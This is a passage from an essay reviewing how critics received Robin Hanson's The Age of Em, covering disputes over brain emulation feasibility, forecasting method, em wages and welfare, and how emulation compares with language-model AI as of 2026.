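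Jones compared this with simulating the processor in a mobile phone. No two processors are identical atom for atom, but engineers can predict what any of them will do because they designed the circuits so that small physical differences don't affect the logic. A simulation can therefore copy the digital layer and ignore the atoms. Nobody designed the brain, so Jones saw no reason to expect it to have a similarly separate layer. Protein molecules in living cells process information by changing shape, and he concluded that a true simulation of the brain would have to work at the scale of molecules, which would take far more computing power than is now in prospect.

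In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that evolution does design things. It divides bodies into organs with separate functions, and a system that processes signals has to keep them apart from other activity in the material. He added that some chips can already rewire themselves as they run, and that randomness is easy to imitate. He also noted that 200,000 people use artificial ears, which work without copying a natural ear molecule by molecule.

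Artificial ears are weaker evidence than they seem, because an artificial ear only has to send a usable signal to a brain that can learn to interpret it, whereas an em has to reproduce what one particular brain has already learned. A reader on Overcoming Bias mentioned a more troubling case. The researcher Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on programmable chips and found one that depended on stray electrical effects in the hardware, with no clean digital layer. This shows that evolution can produce what Jones feared, but not that it did so in brains, which have to keep working despite constant small changes in their material.

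Jones was certain that nobody alive now would be uploaded, but less sure that uploading could never happen. Hanson allows about a century for the technology, so the two are closer on timing than their tone suggests. They mainly disagree about how much of a cell's chemistry a model can leave out, and neither could settle that by appealing to general design principles.

In his review of the book, which Hanson quoted, Jones was also sceptical of its social science. He argued that we know about foragers' values only from the few societies that survived long enough for anthropologists to describe them, with whatever biases they had. Hanson replied that he would rather trust the experts in each field than Jones's general doubt. But expertise about foragers doesn't by itself show that their values are a guide to ems.

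### Weather, climate and societies

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, enjoyed the book but doubted that social science could support such forecasts. In *The Age of Em Won't Happen*, a post on the academic group blog Crooked Timber, Farrell (2016) thought Hanson relied on the ideas that societies evolve and that evolution quickly brings them to the most efficient arrangement. He saw little sign of the second. He argued that when firms come to resemble one another, politics and a liking for the familiar explain it at least as well as efficiency does. Following the philosopher Ernest Gellner, he wanted social scientists to identify the forces that limit the range of possible futures rather than try to predict which one will happen.

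He therefore saw almost no difference between Hanson's project and good science fiction. He offered Hannu Rajaniemi's novels as an alternative. In them, the techniques that create emulated minds can also reshape and break those minds, and vast hierarchies live by exploiting them. He also couldn't tell whether Hanson's ems were free agents or slaves. Hanson replied that much of the book doesn't depend on which they are.

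In *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared his work to predicting climate. Scientists can't forecast the weather on a given day months ahead, but they can predict how overall weather patterns will shift if something basic changes, such as the amount of carbon in the air. He thought Farrell was treating all social prediction as weather forecasting. He also argued that if we can learn about the range of possible futures by looking at examples, as Farrell believed, we are already learning something about which outcomes are likely.

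The analogy with climate science works best for wages. A planet that traps more heat will warm up whatever the weather does, because its energy has to balance. Similarly, competition between copies will push pay down whatever else the society is like. But unlike the planet's warming, the fall in pay depends on choices. Ems could agree to limit copying, and Hanson has to assume that they don't. Climate scientists can also test their models against a long record of past climates, while Hanson's estimate of em growth draws on two earlier transitions.

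The rules of economics may change, too. Neel Krishnaswami, commenting on Farrell's post, pointed out that economists usually take people's preferences as given. If owners could program what an em wants, much of the mathematics based on that assumption would no longer apply. Hanson avoids the problem by assuming that nobody understands ems well enough to rewrite them, but a reader on Overcoming Bias suggested that owners could instead give ems the equivalent of drugs and reset any side effects. Another comment there was that much of economics still describes people on amphetamines. That seems right for prices and wages, but less so for friendship or marriage. One reader expected economics to apply even to extraterrestrials, but didn't expect them to form couples.

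So the comparison with climate supports Hanson's forecasts of wages much better than his forecasts of em marriages or swearing. Hanson suspected that Farrell had taken him to be more confident than he was, since he meant his scenario as one point with wide uncertainty around it. That would answer Farrell if readers could see how wide the uncertainty was for each forecast, but they can't tell from Hanson's general statement of confidence whether to trust a claim about wages more than one about religion.

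Paul Musgrave, another political scientist, was more willing to accept the method. In his blog review *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em*, Musgrave (2016) remarked that universities have departments of history but none of the future, although nearly all of us will live there. He thought Hanson was betting that much of social science is as universal as parts of physics, so that commodity markets would work the same way in the Klingon Empire as in Babylon. He wanted scholars to find out which features of human society any large group of intelligent agents would share, and which exist because we are animals that evolved on Earth. An answer would help separate Hanson's stronger forecasts from his weaker ones.

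Musgrave's main complaint was that the book is too optimistic about peace. He found only two and a half pages on war, though the ems Hanson describes care about status, belong to clans and guard their intellectual property. Rivals can't easily split such things between them, which makes fighting more likely. War tends to create governments with the power to coerce, so Musgrave thought Hanson would then need a theory of the state, which is missing from his account of a largely stateless em world. Breeding or editing ems to be peaceful might not help for long, since one predator able to copy itself could overturn the arrangement.

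## How did futurists and rationalists receive it, and how has their main objection fared?

Tyler Cowen, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason, praised the book months before it came out and later said he didn't believe its forecast. In January, he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *The Age of Em, by Robin Hanson* (2016) that he had offered two possible blurbs. The one he printed called Hanson "one of our most original and important thinkers" and added only, "This is his book."

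Cowen called the book a Straussian commentary on the world we live in, meaning (after the philosopher Leo Strauss) that its real subject is hidden behind its stated one. He thought Hanson was often describing our own society, with a few details changed to make a moral point. Cowen also read the book as a satire on social science and as a theodicy, an attempt to reconcile God with the existence of suffering.

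Hanson's explanation of his style is evidence against the idea that the book has a hidden message. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes, Hanson says he wanted his scenario to sound less like a comic book or a science fiction film and more like a history text or a business casebook. Readers can learn about the present from the book, as Levitin did, without assuming that Hanson hid a message in it.

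A reader kept asking Cowen whether any of this would happen, and in June he answered no in Marginal Revolution's *Do I think Robin Hanson's "Age of Em" actually will happen?* (2016), though he still called the book stimulating and wonderful. The neuroscientists he knew had never mentioned such a future to him. The people who predicted it claimed expertise in several neighbouring fields but hadn't convinced the specialists, and he noticed that they shared an early love of science fiction. He also saw no sign of ems in market prices, such as those of 100-year bonds, and Hanson himself has long argued that prices are good estimates.

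Bond prices are a weaker test than Cowen suggested. Suppose a 100-year bond pays 4 per cent, investors discount future payments at 4 per cent a year, and they see a 10 per cent chance that ems will arrive in year 80 and make every later payment worthless. The payments after year 80 account for only about 4 per cent of the bond's price today, so the prospect of ems would lower the price by less than half of 1 per cent, too little to distinguish from ordinary market movements. A commenter on Hanson's answer on Overcoming Bias doubted that markets had priced in even the internet by 1993.

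Another commenter there, who mentions cuts to his own review and seems to be Levitin, thought most neuroscientists would agree that emulation would eventually happen. Like Cowen, he was relying on his impression of the profession.

Despite his disbelief, Cowen included the book in Marginal Revolution's *The best non-fiction books of 2016* (2016) that November, where he said it had created a new genre. On his website, Fourmilab (2016), the programmer John Walker listed it first among the non-fiction he had read that year.

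### Testing the method on an old forecast

Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex was the fullest response from the rationalists, an online community concerned with reasoning well and with the future of AI. He had read Hanson since about 2008 and said that hardly anyone had influenced his thinking more. By Hanson's count, the review was 9,000 words long, or 6 per cent of the book's length. Alexander highly recommended the book, but he doubted its method, disliked the world it describes and thought other AI would probably arrive before ems.

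Hanson had cited several past successes to show that people can forecast the distant future. Alexander pointed out that nearly all of them looked only 10 to 30 years ahead and mostly predicted simple quantities. The exception was a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins describing life a century later. Alexander judged only eight of its 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw cameras that could send pictures across the world, but expected peas as large as beets and an English alphabet without C, X or Q.

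By Alexander's count, eight of Watkins's 28 predictions came true, or 29 per cent. That is close to the 30 per cent of future situations that Hanson hopes to inform usefully if his assumptions hold, and well above the 10 per cent he claims without that condition. Watkins's record is therefore compatible with Hanson's stated confidence, but it makes that confidence look less useful, because a reader in 1900 couldn't have known which eight predictions to believe. Brian Clegg had accused Hanson of picking out forecasts that came true, but most of Watkins's predictions, the most ambitious of the set, had not.

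Alexander thought Watkins had dropped the three letters because they were inefficient, and he saw the same reasoning in Hanson, who often assumes that a more competitive world will adopt better institutions. Farrell also doubted whether societies evolve towards efficiency.

Neerav Kingsland, another blogger, asked whether a hunter-gatherer could have predicted the industrial world. Hanson replied that today's sciences help us understand farming and foraging societies in some detail, which suggests that those sciences apply beyond our own era. But we have evidence about those societies, so explaining them is easier than predicting a society that nobody has observed.

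Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was more interested in examining Hanson's method than in attacking the book. In *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he noted that futurists usually write several scenarios because any single one will almost certainly be wrong. Each added detail also makes a story more convincing but less likely. He treated Hanson's scenario as one vivid example from somewhere in the middle of the possibilities, and suggested looking for the smallest changes in its assumptions that would radically alter the outcome.

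Sandberg predicted that the book would become a classic, partly because it gave readers so much to dispute. He also thought anyone who later wrote science fiction about uploading would have to define their work in relation to Hanson's scenario.

Peter McCluskey, on his blog Bayesian Investor, put the chance of that scenario at much less than 50 per cent but thought it well worth studying. He found it odd that Hanson gives swearing more than half as much space as democracy.

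### Would ems still want anything but work?

McCluskey also asked how close to subsistence em wages would be, because life at 50 per cent above subsistence would differ greatly from life at 1 per cent above. Hanson hadn't estimated this in the book, but in a comment on the review he guessed that 10 per cent above was typical. On Overcoming Bias, he suggested that a typical em might have roughly two extra hours a day to spend as it liked, and would probably use most of them competing for status, perhaps at work.

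Alexander feared that ems would stop even wanting free time. Hanson allows for small changes to em minds, such as suppressing sexual desire, but Alexander expected employers to go much further. They could apply the equivalent of a stimulant only to the brain regions where it helps concentration. The em would have no body to suffer side effects, and employers could restore a saved copy if its mind broke down. They could also control an em's reward centre so that it enjoyed only its current task, a condition he thought more degrading than slavery. Caplan had expected employers to select docile people, but Alexander thought they could make ems docile.

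Alexander imagined this process ending in an "Ascended Economy", an idea he based on his reading of the writer Nick Land. In his example, a battery company replaces its workers with robots and its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. It borrows from banks run by algorithms and sells batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to similar companies. Output keeps growing, but no person gets anything from it. He saw almost no interesting difference between that economy and one staffed by fully altered ems. Text Patterns, a blog at The New Atlantis, quoted the battery example at length in a post on algorithms and human well-being.

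Hanson answered in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that human habits of mind survive because they are useful. Breaks improve productivity, and the gains don't seem to depend much on how motivated the worker is. A wandering mind can notice hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to those who build relationships, and love and sex can help with that. His example was Alexander himself, who wrote long essays while holding a demanding job as a psychiatrist. Hanson thought an em economy would want many copies of him, largely unchanged.

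This is a good argument against reducing minds to bare concentration, but it doesn't address the worry about reward. An em could take breaks, daydream usefully and make friends at work while its employer decided what gave it pleasure.

Copying also makes small alterations more valuable than they would be in humans. A reader commenting on Hanson's reply argued that if researchers made one em that did the same work with 10 per cent less computing power, its copies could take over a whole industry. Researchers would therefore have a strong motive to keep looking for such changes. Hanson offered no long-term assurances and limited his claim about thoughtless workers to the early em era. But a typical em experiences a thousand years each calendar year, so even a short era would give the researchers plenty of time.

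Alexander compared the em world with Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which people are comfortable but have lost much else that we value. *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016), an op-ed for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, drew a more hopeful lesson from the same novel. It argued that much of what Huxley described, such as mass consumerism and freer attitudes to sex, is now commonplace, yet most people would choose life today over life in the 1930s. It suggested that attitudes to ems might change in the same way.

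The reviewer still wanted readers to ask whether they wanted this future, and wrote that if ems take over, it will be because humans chose the transition. In Hanson's scenario, however, about a thousand suitable volunteers are enough to start the em economy. Everyone else would have a choice only if governments or the public could stop those volunteers.

### Would other AI come first?

Hanson's scenario depends on ems arriving before other human-level AI, and Alexander thought the evidence for this was weak. Hanson's experts estimated that they had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years, which implies a total of 200 to 400 years (20 ÷ 0.10 and 20 ÷ 0.05). Alexander reported this as at least 400 years, but 400 is the top of the range.

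Alexander objected that Hanson had put these questions to AI researchers informally and set aside published surveys of hundreds of them. By Hanson's own account, AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson hadn't asked any neuroscientists when ems would arrive, and had relied on a few enthusiastic futurists for his estimate of about a century.

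The division also depends on progress staying at the same pace. Alexander expected it to speed up as the economy grew and more money went into AI. Hanson answers in the book that extra funding usually buys much less than a proportionate increase in progress, citing a 2011 study by Alston and colleagues. Alexander looked it up and found that it related crop productivity to government spending on agricultural research. He didn't think it could support a claim about AI, especially since private research money often has much larger effects than public money.

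Hanson's estimate depends heavily on the assumption of a constant pace. If AI research started at the experts' average pace but doubled its pace every ten years, the remaining 90 to 95 per cent of the distance would take about 37 to 48 years instead of 180 to 380. Hanson had some reason to assume a constant pace, because his experts had noticed no acceleration. But his figures are compatible with the surveys he set aside if progress speeds up later.

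Alexander added that engineers usually succeed without copying biology. Cars don't imitate muscles, and the Wright brothers' first aeroplane didn't flap its wings. In 2016, AI programs could beat chess grandmasters, while emulation researchers were still struggling to make an emulated worm move.

A reader on Overcoming Bias expected, on grounds of cost, that training neural networks would succeed before scanning brains did. Businesses already used these networks, which are programs that learn from examples, while scanning a brain would require a whole new technology.

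Hanson didn't answer these points in his reply to Alexander. He called the scenario's likelihood an auxiliary topic on which he claimed less expertise, and said Alexander had accepted pretty much all the claims within the book's main focus. A book can reasonably work out what follows from an assumption without defending it at length, but Hanson's claim to inform at least 10 per cent of future situations is unconditional, so it depends on how likely ems are to come first.

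Sandberg thought there were fairly strong arguments that emulation is possible, and regretted that Hanson had spent so little effort on them. To him, the book therefore looked a little too much like an outrageous assumption followed by its consequences.

Hanson held to his view as AI improved. Notes from a 2019 conversation published by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, record that he still expected human-level AI to take a long time. He thought that, from the outside, the AI boom at the time didn't look different from earlier ones.

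### Emulation and trained AI by 2026

Hanson's timetable for emulation has held up much better than his timetable for other AI. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, reviews progress since Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. Researchers have now mapped the connections in several adult fruit fly brains. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

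But no method can yet record every spike from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. Researchers also don't know which biological details a faithful emulation needs, the question behind Jones's case against uploading. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

Max Schons, who led the project, describes the best models so far in *Building Brains on a Computer*. In 2024 a group at Berkeley used the wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain to reproduce aspects of feeding and grooming. They had to silence most of the virtual brain to do it, and their model doesn't fly, learn or sing.

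In the same year, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120th the speed of a real brain. The researchers had guessed at the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

Schons also answers doubts like Levitin's about the lack of an emulated ant brain, noting that small animals are sometimes harder to study than large ones. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, but it twists so much as it crawls that researchers have recorded fewer than a third of them at once in a freely moving worm. The lack of a working worm emulation is therefore weaker evidence against emulating larger brains than it first appears.

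Schons thinks scientists could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, while MIT's McGovern Institute reports estimates of 10 to 15 years. If emulations of small brains succeed, he tentatively expects the first human emulation by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take another 20 to 50 years. Even the later dates fall within the century or so Hanson allowed.

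Other AI has advanced far faster than Hanson expected. Large language models, trained on vast amounts of text, now do a great deal of intellectual work without copying anyone's brain. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Schons says these models replicate some human behaviour but process information through a different architecture. Elsewhere, he compares them with aeroplanes, which fly without feathers. Alexander had made nearly the same comparison nine years earlier to argue against emulation.

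Hanson's arithmetic would put human-level AI no earlier than the 2190s. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, have been arguing about a forecast that gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027.

djbinder, a writer on the rationalist site LessWrong, compared the costs of the two technologies in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026). Each em would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. In Hanson's terms, that would be the em's subsistence wage. A senior human professional costs about $200 an hour, so no employer would hire the em for ordinary work.

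By djbinder's estimate, an em could run at up to about five times human speed, while Hanson's typical em runs at a thousand times. The simulation has to update its neurons for every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At a thousand times human speed, the chips would have a tenth of a microsecond for each update, less than a message takes to cross their network and return.

These figures are rough and based on present hardware. djbinder says that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations. Hanson assumed that computers would become much cheaper, but that would help ordinary AI too, and the chips needed for one em could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current frontier model.

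Most emulation models also keep the connections between neurons fixed, so they can't learn or form new memories. djbinder thinks such an em might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but a spur in Hanson's economy needs to work for hours.

So Alexander and the readers who predicted that trained AI would advance faster than emulation were right. djbinder thinks emulation could matter during the arrival of advanced AI only if governments agreed to halt AI development worldwide and ems offered some safety benefit that nothing cheaper could provide, and puts the chance of both at about 1 per cent.

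Alexander was less accurate about what AI would be like. He expected it to be totally inhuman, but language models learn from human writing, and djbinder argues that they already encode a rich model of human values.

### Copyable workers without brain scans

Sandberg had noticed in 2016 that some of Hanson's economics didn't depend on ems. He called labour that can be copied "economic plutonium". He argued that if owners can turn capital almost directly into workers, the economy will probably grow radically, whether those workers are ems or other AI.

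Hanson's argument about wages applies to AI systems in much the same way. Once several firms offer systems that can do a job, each firm can run more copies for the price of the hardware, and competition pushes the price of the work down towards that cost. As with em clans, this requires enough rivals. People would then depend increasingly on what they owned, as humans do in the book. Hanson's forecasts about marriage, retirement and religion are harder to apply to AI because he derived them from the habits of human minds.

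Some later writers use Hanson's name for the economic argument alone. In a discussion of *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, an AI scenario posted on LessWrong, one participant sees plausible arguments for two long-run outcomes. One is "Hansonian zero-slack Malthusian competition", in which rivalry leaves nobody with anything to spare, and the other is a permanent lock-in. The phrase is a little harsher than Hanson's own guess that a typical em would earn 10 per cent above subsistence.

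Some proposals for making AI safer also involve copying the best people, by scanning a few trusted individuals and running many fast copies of them during the most dangerous period of AI development. djbinder rejects this mainly because of timing and cost. Even if emulation were ready, 1 per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 could run only about 50 ems. The scan would also kill the volunteer, and small errors in the model could leave the em "effectively drunk or insane".

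Hanson was still presenting the book in 2026, under its original title and subtitle, at a meeting in Puerto Rico of the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit.
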